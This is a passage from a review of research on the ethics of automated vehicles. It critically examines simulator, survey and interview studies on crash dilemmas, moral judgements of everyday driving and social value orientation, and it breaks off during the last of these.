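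Nobody knows how often drivers face a moral dilemma in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die can't report whether they faced one, and survivors may not have realised that they did. Bonnefon and colleagues respond to the objection that such dilemmas are rare by arguing that even unlikely events will occur once there are millions of AVs. If a true dilemma arose once in a billion miles, there would be ten a year among a million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year.

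Both groups also argue that the need for a rule doesn't depend on how often it applies. They are right in that the software will do something when the brakes fail, whether or not anyone planned for it. A car that can only brake and stay in its lane follows the rule that Paulo and colleagues' respondents liked best, even if its engineers never considered the moral question. This doesn't mean the rule has to mention age, gender or status. If a car can't reliably tell a child from a short adult, its designers have a practical reason to ignore age, in addition to the German reason.

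Ten dilemmas a year would also be a tiny part of the risk that a million cars pose to other people. The same cars would pass cyclists many millions of times a year, and leaving a slightly smaller gap each time could injure far more people than any choice between two victims. The argument that small risks add up over a fleet is a good answer to the engineers, but it applies much more strongly to ordinary overtaking, which none of the forced-choice surveys asked about.

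## Choices made in driving simulators and virtual reality

A simulated drive puts participants at the wheel of a moving car and gives them a few seconds to act, whereas most of the people who answered those surveys did not have to steer and could take longer to think. If the driver does nothing, the car stays in its lane, so a driver who can't decide in time hits whatever is ahead. This makes simulated choices more like real driving than survey answers are, but also harder to interpret, because a collision may result from a preference, hesitation or a steering mistake.

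### Fitting a value to each life

Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) used a simulated drive to collect the kind of human decisions they want cars to match. They recruited 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a virtual reality headset that put them in the driver's seat of a car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from a wall of fog, one in each lane, and the driver picked a lane with the arrow keys. Drivers could not brake, and the keys stopped working about 15 metres before impact, so nobody could avoid the choice by weaving between the lanes. A rising tone indicated how much time remained, and the screen faded to black just before the collision.

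Sütfeld and colleagues paired 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, single people and groups, with each other or with an empty lane, which makes 153 possible pairs. Long sessions in a headset can cause nausea, so each driver faced only nine pairs with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. The researchers pooled everyone's choices, so their results describe the group rather than any individual driver.

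They wanted to know whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could account for the choices. A computer found the 18 values that best fitted the data, along with two more numbers for any general preference for the left lane or for the lane where the car started. Leaving those two aside, the model works like this:

chance of sparing A rather than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

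When two obstacles have equal values, the driver has a 50% chance of sparing each one. With four seconds to decide, the fitted value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. This difference of 0.64 means a 65.5% chance that the driver spares the boy rather than the man.

Adding the same amount to all of these values changes no prediction, so the ratios between them are meaningless. A value 30% higher for a boy than for a man doesn't mean that the boy's life is worth 30% more. Like the survey averages, the values measure how consistently people chose, not how much risk they would trade.

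Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with two others. The first gave each pair of options its own number, which allowed for circular preferences. When participants had four seconds to decide, it ranked a goat above a boar, a boar above a deer, and a deer above a goat. The second had only five values, one each for an empty lane, objects, animals, single people and groups. The researchers tested each model on choices they had not used to fit it.

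| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct with 4 seconds | Correct with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The circular preference about goats was probably noise, because the model that allowed for it predicted new choices slightly worse, so one scale is enough for these choices. The model with one value per category, which treats a boy, a man and a woman as interchangeable, did practically as well as the one with a value per obstacle. The 91% mostly shows that drivers spare people before animals and animals before objects, which few people would dispute. Sütfeld and colleagues had expected distinctions within each category to improve the predictions, but could not confirm this.

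The scale may also fail on the comparisons that people argue about most. It gave men a slightly higher value than women and predicted that drivers who had to choose between a man and a woman would hit the man 42% of the time. Drivers faced this choice only five times and hit the man in four of them. Five choices are far too few to establish a preference for sparing women, but they show that a model can score over 90% without anyone having properly tested it on a controversial case.

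The researchers also excluded three people because their choices contradicted the model more than half the time. This inflates the model's measured accuracy, but only slightly. Even if all 27 of their four-second choices had contradicted its predictions, the accuracy of the model with one value per obstacle would have fallen only to about 89%.

### Separating values from slips

When drivers had one second to decide, all three models were about 11 percentage points less accurate, and the fitted values covered only half the range. Hurried drivers might care less about the difference between a child and a goat, or they might care just as much but press the wrong key. Either would bring the fitted values closer together.

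Trials with an empty lane help to separate these explanations. Sütfeld and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately hit an obstacle when the other lane was free, so they counted every such collision as an error. Drivers made this error in 2.8% of the relevant trials with four seconds and in 12.0% with one second.

A rough calculation suggests that slips explain most of the change. If drivers accidentally reversed their intended choice at those rates in every trial, the accuracy of the model with one value per obstacle would fall from 91.6% to about 83.5%, even if their values stayed the same. The actual accuracy was 80.8%, so slips would account for roughly three quarters of the drop. Slips may account for all of it, because drivers take longer to recognise two obstacles than to notice that a lane is empty.

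Failures to react do not fully explain the slips. If drivers had run out of time, they would have stayed in their starting lane too often, but with one second to decide they showed no bias towards staying and changed lanes more often than with four seconds. Only when they had more time did they show a small bias towards staying. It mattered when the two obstacles were in the same category, when it corresponded to staying about 62% of the time. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have used the extra time to consider their own guilt, and felt less guilty if they didn't intervene.

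Another experiment shows that researchers could easily mistake poor steering for a moral choice. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes a study in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in low visibility. When they had to hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43% steered towards the one. When other drivers in the same study faced five pedestrians on one side and nobody on the other, only 62.5% avoided the five. No moral theory recommends hitting five people when the other side is empty, so the 43% figure alone is weak evidence that drivers rejected saving more lives. Eye tracking showed that drivers looked less to the left and right at the critical moment, so some may never have noticed the empty side.

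### Text, drawings and headsets

Simulators are expensive, so they are worth using only if they reveal something a questionnaire can't. Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) separated three differences between a simulated drive and a survey: the drive shows a scene instead of describing it, uses a headset instead of an ordinary screen, and limits the time to respond.

In the first experiment, 43 people used a headset with about four seconds per choice, and 42 used a desktop screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as three-dimensional scenes and others as words on a grey background. In the second experiment, 93 people saw both kinds of dilemma in a headset, with either about four seconds or less than two to decide.

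Across all these conditions, people spared children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women about 60%. The differences between conditions were small by comparison. Having less than two seconds to choose weakened the preference for the young, just as a one-second limit had brought the values closer together in the earlier experiment. A four-second limit had no clear effect, which makes sense because people with no time limit made most of their choices within four seconds.

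In the second experiment, participants spared elderly people more often in the three-dimensional scenes than in the text. Seeing an old person may make people more sympathetic than reading the word "elderly". A simpler explanation is that the figures didn't look old enough, and some participants said they needed longer to tell them from other adults.

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. That seems right about whom people prefer to save, but the evidence is weaker on how strong those preferences are. The same people answered the text and scene versions, so they may have repeated earlier answers to be consistent. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, gave each person only one version of their experiment to avoid this problem. The comparison of headset and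 desktop used separate groups, but its results on age and on staying in lane were inconclusive, so they don't rule out an effect.

In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) found that the format matters more. They showed 103 people black-and-white drawings of traffic scenes and 101 people colour animations of the same scenes. Participants watched as bystanders, without steering, and rated the relevance of moral attributes from 1 to 5, as in the researchers' earlier survey.

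When harm was unlikely, people who saw drawings rated damage to the car as more relevant than physical harm (3.81 versus 3.58), while people who saw animations rated physical harm well above damage to the car (3.77 versus 3.11). In life-or-death scenes, the animations raised the rating for a pedestrian's moral responsibility from 3.12 to 3.55.

Gros and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a shift towards utilitarianism, but they classify responsibility under fairness, and ratings for social status also rose. A simpler explanation is that the animations made the scenes look more dangerous. Only 50% of responses to the animations correctly identified the low-risk scenes, compared with 60% for the drawings. The researchers also tested the two groups about a year apart, and the animations added colour, movement, depth and background detail at once, so the study can't show which difference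 mattered.

The two sets of results are compatible. In a forced choice, a strong preference for saving a child over an elderly person can persist when the format changes, and a rating from 1 to 5 can move by half a point without changing whom anyone would save. But a planner uses weights, so a shift like the one for car damage could change how it drives. Engineers therefore have more reason to worry about the format than the stability of the forced choices suggests.

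The 29 papers covered by *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* also suggest that virtual reality changes people's choices less in traffic dilemmas than in the footbridge case, perhaps because steering into one person feels similar to steering into another. According to the review, however, results are hard to compare because laboratories use different equipment, scenes and controls, so the field needs standard protocols.

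### Risking one's own life

Drivers in the Sütfeld experiments could not sacrifice themselves, but participants in other simulator studies could. In a study of 40 people by Frison, Wintersberger and Riener, which the review summarises, participants chose between killing pedestrians and harming themselves. Even when they had no chance of survival, they refused to kill the pedestrians in slightly more than half of the scenarios. They were noticeably more willing to risk their own lives when they had a 25% chance of survival. When children were in danger, fewer than one in five participants saved themselves.

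Bergmann and colleagues found that 70% of drivers would sacrifice themselves for a group of five to seven pedestrians. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* reports a similar willingness when at least five lives were at stake. The two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence, because both had 189 participants and Kallioinen and colleagues describe Bergmann's paper as elaborating on the other. In a much smaller study, none of the 15 participants chose self-sacrifice.

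Participants who sacrifice themselves in virtual reality are in no real danger, so it is easier for them to be brave, or to appear brave to the researcher. Sütfeld and colleagues found in 2019 that people who tend to give socially approved answers made much the same choices as everyone else, but participants in that study were choosing between strangers. The temptation to look good is presumably greater when the alternative is to save oneself by killing a child. The percentages for self-sacrifice are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

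Steering a car also seems to produce different choices from programming one. Kallioinen and colleagues cite a comparison by Luzuriaga and colleagues, in which people who programmed an AV endangered its occupants to save pedestrians more readily than people who drove a simulator. The programmers had time to think and did not see a wall approaching. The drivers may have valued their own lives more highly once they were at the wheel, or they may have reacted by reflex. Either way, an AV that copied the drivers would protect its occupants more than the programmers wanted.

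Surveys of people making calm choices also give conflicting results. Most of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents did not approve of killing a passenger to save one pedestrian. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* combines seven studies in the United States and Denmark in which people took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. According to *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, most participants favoured sacrificing the passenger to save the pedestrian, even when they took the passenger's perspective, though they were less willing to do so than those who took the pedestrian's.

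People may not stick to such a decision if they can change it at the last moment. *Willingness to take responsibility* used videos and text to ask people whether they would take back control after learning which path their AV would follow. When the car was going to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% said they would. Even among those who had intended to make the same choice as the car, 77.4% said so. Some of them may have wanted to make the sacrifice themselves, so taking over doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the car's choice. But a rule that people accept in advance would have little effect if most of them took the wheel whenever the car was about to apply it.

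### Programming a car alongside other people

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people online to program an AV that meets five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could hit the wall and endanger its driver, or continue and endanger the pedestrians. Instead of making death certain, the researchers varied the chance of serious injury.

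In one experiment, 111 people could choose how high the risk to five pedestrians had to be before the car should turn into a wall. They set this threshold higher when the risk to the driver was higher, but it rose by less than the driver's risk did. People would therefore accept a larger risk to themselves to protect the pedestrians from a smaller one.

This choice is more useful for designing a planner than any choice between certain deaths, because it trades one risk for another. It also tests how equally people treat themselves and others. Someone who counted all six people equally would hit the wall whenever the risk to each pedestrian was more than a fifth of the risk to the driver. With a 50% risk to the driver, the threshold would be 10%. Someone with a threshold between 10% and 50% would be giving each pedestrian some weight, but less than they gave themselves.

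Another of the experiments suggests that many people did favour themselves. When the driver and the pedestrians faced the same percentage risk, people became less likely to choose the wall as that risk increased from 10% to 90%. At equal risk, five pedestrians would on average suffer more injuries than one driver, so anyone trying to minimise injuries would always have chosen the wall.

Participants believed that three other people were programming their own cars at the same time, but a computer script made the others' choices. In the fourth experiment, the scripted choices mostly protected either the pedestrians or the drivers. In *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?*, a University of Southern California article, Blumenthal (2021) reports that the share of participants willing to risk their own safety rose from 30% to 50% when they learned that their peers had done so. Gratch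 says in the article that selfish peers also make people more selfish. The 20-point difference may therefore reflect both selfish peers lowering the share and unselfish peers raising it.

Many of de Melo and colleagues' participants did not choose to protect themselves, although some theorists had predicted that people free to choose their car's settings would all end up doing so. This complicates the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described. Some people may accept a risk as long as they aren't the only ones taking it, and a survey that asks each person alone would not show this.

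It also means that manufacturers can't treat the public's preference as fixed. If a company announced that its cars protect pedestrians, customers might become more willing to accept that policy. However, the participants had no car and faced no danger, and they gave up very little by conforming to three strangers in an online task.

### Panic and play

In most of these experiments, people knew that they were about to choose whom to hit. Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, tried to surprise drivers instead. They put 16 experienced drivers in a full-sized car surrounded by screens and didn't mention ethics. After at least ten minutes of uneventful driving, a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into the driver's lane, and the brakes failed. The driver could turn left into the bus, turn right into barriers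 or hit the truck head-on.

Nine drivers turned left, three turned right and four didn't swerve. Afterwards they watched a video of the scene and picked the most ethical response. Eleven of the 16 chose something that would have spared the bus, but only seven had spared it while driving. Eight drivers had acted differently from their later answer. The reported test result implies that six of them had hit the bus and later chose to spare it, while two had done the reverse. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

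The comparison is also loose. The researchers had disabled the brakes, but a quarter of the drivers picked braking as the most ethical response, and the researchers counted that answer as sparing the bus. Asking drivers which response is most ethical also differs from asking what they would do.

Fourteen of the drivers found the crash realistic, but none described it as an ethical choice. Pradhan and colleagues couldn't establish whether the drivers had noticed that the vehicle beside the truck was a school bus. A driver who swerved away from the truck without noticing the bus didn't decide to endanger children. A more realistic simulator can therefore provide worse evidence about people's values, because it reproduces the panic that prevents them from acting on those values.

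Drivers in the 2017 Sütfeld experiment expected a choice and had time to make one, but the set-up resembled a game. Critics cited in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* object to its keyboard controls, its warning tone, and the lack of any explanation of why the driver was in the car. In 2019, Sütfeld and colleagues found that the hours people spent playing video games had virtually no influence on their choices. This counts against the idea that frequent players take the dilemmas less seriously than others, but everyone might still treat them as a game.

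There is also an ethical limit to how convincing the scene should be. The review quotes a principle that researchers should not put people through a virtual experience that feels real if the real experience would be wrong to put them through. Pradhan and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of depression, post-traumatic stress or a major crash. This protects participants but leaves out some people whose views on crashes matter.

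### What a better experiment would control

A better experiment would distinguish deliberate choices from mistakes. It should include trials with an empty lane at every time limit, to estimate how often drivers fail to carry out an obvious intention. After each choice, drivers should say what they saw. Eye tracking could confirm whether they looked at both sides, and a real wheel and pedals would record when they started to react. If a driver turned before looking at the alternative, the turn shouldn't count as a preference.

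To compare steering, programming and answering a survey, researchers should randomly assign different people to each task and give them identical scenes, risks and questions. Some drivers should face a single crash after a long ordinary drive, and others a series of dilemmas. If the two groups chose differently, researchers could look for signs of panic in the first and game-like behaviour in the second. Showing drivers a replay would also help distinguish mistakes ("I pressed the wrong key") from choices they stand by ("I'd do it again").

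The scenes should also include more everyday driving, since most of the driving experiments in the review make participants choose whom to hit. A driver approaching a cyclist while another car comes the other way usually has several seconds to decide, so panic and steering errors matter less. Researchers could vary the gap, the speed and the delay, and measure how much room drivers leave, without showing participants a death.

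## Moral judgements of everyday driving

Most people will encounter automated vehicles from the outside, for example as a cyclist or a driver stuck behind one, and will judge what the vehicle has just done instead of choosing what it should do. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) warn that observers judging a stranger's driving tend to give too little weight to the driver's circumstances. They study observers anyway, because regulators and other road users will be in the same position when they assess an automated vehicle.

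### Agent, deed and consequence

Pflanzer and colleagues tested the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model, which Dubljević and Racine proposed in 2014 as a general account of moral judgement. According to the model, people judge an act by the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself (on the road, mainly whether the person obeyed the rules), and its consequences.

People find an act acceptable when the agent, the deed and the consequences are all good, and unacceptable when all three are bad. Mixed cases are harder to judge, as in the paper's example of a drug dealer carrying drugs who drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital, where the child dies. The judgement then depends on how much weight each component has, which researchers have to measure. The components match virtue-based, deontological and utilitarian reasoning, so the model combines these in one judgement instead of treating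 them as rival theories.

To measure the weights, the researchers wrote a story in which a parent is late driving a child to school and the traffic light ahead turns yellow. They varied three details:

- The parent is either caring or abusive.
- The parent either stops or speeds up to beat the red light.
- The child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident.

The three details (character, deed and outcome) have two options each, which makes eight versions. In one, an abusive parent stops at the light but has an accident. Four versions have a caring parent and four have an abusive one, with the same deeds and outcomes in each set. The difference between the two sets' averages is therefore the effect of character. The researchers isolated the effects of the deed and the outcome in the same way.

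### What philosophers thought of the school run

The researchers recruited 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy through a philosophy mailing list and North American philosophy departments. Each participant read one version of the school story and one version of a second story, in which a man takes his disabled mother's cat to the vet. They rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's conduct was, both to them personally and to society, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

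All three components affected the ratings of the school story. The table gives the average ratings across both outcomes.

| | Stops at the light | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Caring parent | 7.77 | 4.59 |
| Abusive parent | 4.67 | 2.87 |

On average, ratings were about 2.4 points higher for a caring parent than for an abusive one, and stopping added about 2.5 points. The paper's averages for the outcome imply that a safe arrival added about 1.4. Stopping raised the rating more for a caring parent (3.2 points) than for an abusive one (1.8), so a single fixed weight for obeying the rules would not describe these judgements well.

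An abusive parent who stopped received almost the same rating as a caring parent who sped up. These ratings may be a poor measure of how participants judged the driving, because participants rated how acceptable the person's conduct was "in the situation", and the situation included the abuse. They could have approved of the stop and still given a low rating because of how the parent treated the child.

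The eight versions of the second story received such similar ratings that the researchers excluded the story from their later analysis, so the firm results come from a single story about a traffic light.

### Whether ethical outlook mattered

Pflanzer and colleagues chose philosophers, expecting them to have definite moral theories. Participants rated how much they cared about people's intentions, about rules and duties, and about happiness and suffering. The researchers clustered these ratings to sort participants into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists. They expected virtue ethicists to give more weight to the parent's character, deontologists to the light and utilitarians to the outcome, but found no significant difference between the groups.

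In NC State's press release *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?*, Dubljević says that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings therefore generalise. The paper shows only that the study detected no difference between the groups, which were poorly suited to revealing one. The "virtue ethicists" cared more about rules and duties than the "deontologists" did (5.47 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale), and more about happiness and suffering than the "utilitarians" did (5.93 against 5.53). They may simply have agreed strongly with everything. There were also only 37 deontologists across eight versions, or about five per version. The paper calls for tests with lay people and in other cultures before the findings are generalised.

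*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, provides better evidence of agreement. The researchers surveyed 457 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal and sorted nearly all of them by ethical outlook into three groups of almost equal size. Ethical outlook again made no significant difference. In a second study with 146 students, a statistical comparison favoured no difference over a difference by about 63 to 1.

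Even so, people with different moral theories can agree about an abusive parent and still disagree about how long a car should wait behind a cyclist. Participants did not have to divide risk between two innocent people in any of the stories, and a utilitarian and a deontologist would be more likely to disagree about that kind of choice.

### The same stories on film

Cecchini and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on how people learn about the drive. About half of the ethicists read lightly adapted versions of the two earlier stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated clips. The students stood in a room with a 360-degree screen, where each judged 15 clips from five stories. The table shows how many points each component added to the ratings when it was good instead of bad.

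| Participants and format | Character | Obeying the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (school story, 2025) | +2.4 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Ethicists, text | +1.1 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
| Ethicists, video | +3.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Students, 360-degree video (personal ratings) | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers higher for breaking the rule, whereas philosophers who read nearly the same text a year earlier had rated them lower. The ethicists' figures average both stories, but this doesn't explain the change, because adding a story that had little effect in 2025 should shrink the effect of the rule, not reverse it.

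Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. They suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified, which is plausible for a parent who speeds up at a yellow light. Whatever the reason, an engineer who used these studies to set a weight for obeying traffic rules could not be confident that the weight should even be positive.

Character was the only component that mattered in every format, and it mattered most on film. But the clips opened with a parent mistreating a child or a man being violent to a stray dog. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that these scenes may have distracted viewers from the accident and exaggerated the importance of character. A milder contrast, such as between a patient driver and an irritable one, would be much closer to ordinary traffic.

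The design of the student study also makes one of its results hard to interpret. Students whom the researchers classed as deontologists rated drivers who followed the rule lower than drivers who broke it. However, the researchers had left out the versions of the clips in which everything was good or everything was bad. As a result, two thirds of the rule-following clips had a bad driver, compared with one third of the rule-breaking clips. If the students disliked bad drivers, this imbalance could produce the result even if they valued obedience.

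Pflanzer and colleagues also point out that participants knew how each drive had ended, which limits the stories' use for programming a car. Two parents who speed up at the same light take the same risk, but one may arrive safely while the other hits a car. People tend to judge the unlucky one more harshly, which philosophers call moral luck. A car's planner has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. To measure how people judge the risk itself, researchers would have to stop the story at the light and tell participants the odds of a crash.

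### Judging a self-driving car and a human driver

All the drivers in these stories were human. Kallioinen and colleagues compared judgements of human drivers and self-driving cars directly, but in crash dilemmas rather than everyday driving. In their first study, 184 people in virtual reality watched a car veer towards one of two groups and chose the more acceptable action. Each participant saw every scene from one viewpoint, as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car had a human driver for some participants, while for others it had no steering wheel and a label saying that it drove itself.

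Participants' choices did not differ significantly between human and computer drivers. In the researchers' statistical model, participants had a 71% chance of preferring to endanger a group of adults rather than a smaller group that included children, and an 84% chance of preferring to endanger people on the pavement rather than twice as many in the road. The second preference conflicts with the German principle that protects uninvolved people, and with the Australian survey in which respondents preferred to spare a bystander.

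When the car had to either hit pedestrians or drive off a cliff, people who took a passenger's viewpoint were less willing to accept driving off the cliff than those who took a pedestrian's or observer's. When the alternative was hitting a parked van, almost everyone preferred that the car hit the van, presumably because the car's occupants had a better chance of surviving.

In the second study, 368 people watched short online animations with one to four pedestrians in a car's path. In some scenes, the car could avoid them only by swerving into a freight train. When the car was self-driving, participants from every viewpoint became clearly more willing to accept the swerve once there were two pedestrians instead of one. When a human was driving, participants who saw the scene as the car's occupant became clearly more willing only at three pedestrians, and observers only at four. Those who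 saw it as a pedestrian already had a 68% chance of accepting the swerve when one pedestrian was in danger.

Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people judge human and machine drivers similarly, but prefer somewhat more strongly that machines minimise harm. This is a fair summary, though the similarity is less certain than it sounds. If the type of driver made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least as large as those in the virtual reality study about 7 to 10 times in 100, depending on the scenario. A larger study might have found a real difference.

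In the three studies reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants also gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave humans in similar roles. Two of the studies were about drivers' mistakes, and one was about a choice between hitting one pedestrian and five. The finding surprised the researchers, since theories of how people explain events suggest that people should see a voluntary human act as more of a cause than a machine's behaviour.

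These results suggest that people apply roughly the same standards to both kinds of driver when judging deeds and consequences. They don't show whether the same is true of character, because Kallioinen and colleagues' animations didn't portray any of the cars as having good or bad character.

### Experts and the double yellow line

Ratings show how much a factor matters to people but not why. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. They first asked what an AV should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, the environment and local custom.

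The experts then watched a video of an AV taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why. Some experts also volunteered what the AV should do.

| Expert | What the AV should do | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
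| Legal researcher, Netherlands | Stay behind | Developers should program AVs to follow traffic rules |
| AV safety consultant, US | Overtake | Less disruption and risk, lower emissions, less stress for the cyclist |
| Researcher on road users and infrastructure, Netherlands | Overtake | Safer and more comfortable, with less work for the driver |
| Researcher on human–AI interaction and ethics, Netherlands | Overtake | Avoids frustration and the risks of disrupted traffic |
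| Behavioural scientist, Netherlands | Overtake | Safe if it leaves the cyclist enough room |
| Driving-strategy consultant, US | Overtake | Keeps traffic moving steadily |

Only the legal researcher said the car should stay behind. The paper is inconsistent about a British human-factors researcher, whom it lists among those in favour of overtaking but also describes as advocating strict rule-following on principle.

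The law was less clear than the video implied. A British safety consultant pointed out that drivers in the UK may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. The experts also disagreed about safety, which some gave as a reason to wait and others as a reason to pass.

The interviewers asked for predictions, and only some experts added a recommendation, so these answers should not be read as a vote. Several experts also expected the passenger to take the wheel and overtake, which is possible in a car with driver assistance but not in a driverless taxi, so they were describing a different vehicle from an AV. The empty lane and the important meeting may also have made overtaking seem more reasonable than it would on a busy road. Several experts spoke up for the cyclist, but Suryana and colleagues did not select anyone to represent cyclists.

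Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. An AV should always put safety first. It may act pragmatically for the sake of comfort, efficiency or the environment if safety is "fully maintained". It should obey the law by default but may depart from it within limits when obedience conflicts with something more important.

The condition in the second guideline is hard to apply because crossing into the opposite lane almost always adds some risk. If "fully maintained" means no extra risk, the car can hardly ever overtake. If it means an acceptable amount of extra risk, someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. The researcher on human–AI interaction and ethics recognised this problem, observing that a car that insisted on zero risk might never move.

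The experts' tolerance for crossing the line also suggests why the weight of a rule varies so much in the ADC studies. A parent who speeds up at a yellow light mainly gains time, while a car that crosses a solid line to pass a cyclist also gives the cyclist more room. Researchers who record both simply as violations miss this difference, which made most of these experts willing to break the rule.

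### What could stand in for character

An AV has no intentions in the human sense, so the agent component can't apply to it unchanged. Cecchini and colleagues argue that an AV's goals and driving style are still "functional analogs" of intention and character. They suggest that developers could design AVs to express good character through gentle acceleration and braking or courtesy at intersections.

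People seem to see character in the way a car drives. In the Michigan study, participants readily rated how agreeable or conscientious a simulated AV appeared. But driving style is a risky substitute for the character described in the ADC experiments, where participants learned about a driver's character mostly from acts unrelated to driving, such as mistreating a child. An AV performs no such acts. Its style consists entirely of how it accelerates, brakes and gives way, so researchers who rate a close pass as both a bad deed and a sign of bad character count it twice.

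One way to avoid this is to reserve "character" for a pattern across many trips. A single close pass may be a mistake, but a car that squeezes past cyclists whenever it is late has a disposition to do so. Developers can examine that disposition more thoroughly in software than in a person, because they can run the same program through thousands of simulated situations.

The purpose of the trip could stand in for intent. Pflanzer and colleagues mention the moral difference between rushing an injured person to hospital and fleeing the police after a robbery. An AV could accept an emergency as a reason to drive faster, but passengers could lie about one, and pedestrians wouldn't know why the car was going fast. The purpose also belongs to the passenger, so a car that drives a robber home carefully hasn't behaved badly.

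An AV's cost function is the closest thing it has to a motive. Like the drivers who wait behind a cyclist for different reasons, two AVs could leave a cyclist the same metre, one because its planner gives a high weight to the cyclist's risk and the other because its planner gives a high weight to repair costs. Only the second would move closer if repairs became cheap. We can therefore learn from a planner's weights some of what we learn from a person's character. The weights also reflect choices by people who do have intentions, so it makes sense to praise or blame the company for them.

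Suryana and colleagues use a theory of "meaningful human control", which researchers first developed for autonomous weapons. Its tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Suryana and colleagues define reasons as considerations that justify an action rather than the motives that produce it, so a car can satisfy the condition without wanting anything. For example, the car should leave more room if a cyclist wobbles, and wait more readily if its passenger is no longer in a hurry.

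The tracking condition avoids the puzzle about machine intent, but it doesn't replace everything that character contributes. A considerate driver balances the claims of the cyclist, the passenger and the lawmaker well, whereas a car may respond to all three and still give one of them far too little weight. The condition alone does not define a good balance, so engineers who write software that scores paths against people's reasons have to choose the weights.

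Researchers could test whether the public would judge an AV by its motives. They could show all participants the same film of an AV passing a cyclist, but tell some that the company had tuned the car to save time and others that it had done so to protect cyclists. A third group could learn only how closely the car usually passes. Any difference in ratings would come from what participants believed about the car or its maker, since they would all have seen the same action and outcome. If the ratings did differ, regulators would also have evidence that a company could win approval by advertising good intentions without giving cyclists any more room.

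## Social motives measured from recorded driving

In the school-run experiments, researchers told people what a driver was like and asked them to judge his driving. Researchers who study recorded traffic instead infer what a driver cared about from how the car moved. This gives them preferences revealed by driving on real roads rather than stated in a questionnaire.

Recorded driving can show social motives only where road users interact, because a driver alone on a motorway shows nothing about how she treats other people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, count road users as interacting when their behaviour seems to respond to the chance that they will both soon want the same space. Researchers therefore concentrate on merges, crossings and turns across oncoming traffic.

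### Selfishness as an angle

Much of this work uses social value orientation (SVO), a psychological measure of how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Researchers write it as an angle, φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own outcome + sin(φ) × other's outcome

At 0°, a person counts only their own outcome. At 45° they weight both outcomes equally, and at 90° they count only the other person's. Below 0° they give the other person's outcome a negative weight, so they count the other's loss as a gain. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, call people near 0° egoistic, near 45° prosocial, near 90° altruistic and near −45° competitive.

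The angle comes from experiments in which people divide money or points between themselves and another person. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) credits Griesinger and colleagues with the geometric version, which plots each division on a graph with one person's share on each axis. In the triple-dominance test, one of several that psychologists now use, a person might choose between 5 points each, 6 for themselves and 3 for the other, or 5 for themselves and 1 for the other. A prosocial person chooses the equal split, an individualist chooses the 6 points, and a competitive person chooses the option with the widest gap. The ring and slider tests use more divisions and produce an angle instead of a type. According to Schwarting and colleagues, about half of people come out as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic.

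Applying the formula to traffic means deciding what each manoeuvre is worth to each driver. Suppose a driver on a main road meets a car joining from a ramp. Going first is worth 4 to her and −3 to the other driver, and yielding is worth 1 to her and 2 to the other driver. She yields when

cos φ + 2 sin φ > 4 cos φ − 3 sin φ

which simplifies to tan φ > 0.6, or an angle above about 31°. At that angle, she gives the other driver's outcome 60% of the weight she gives her own.

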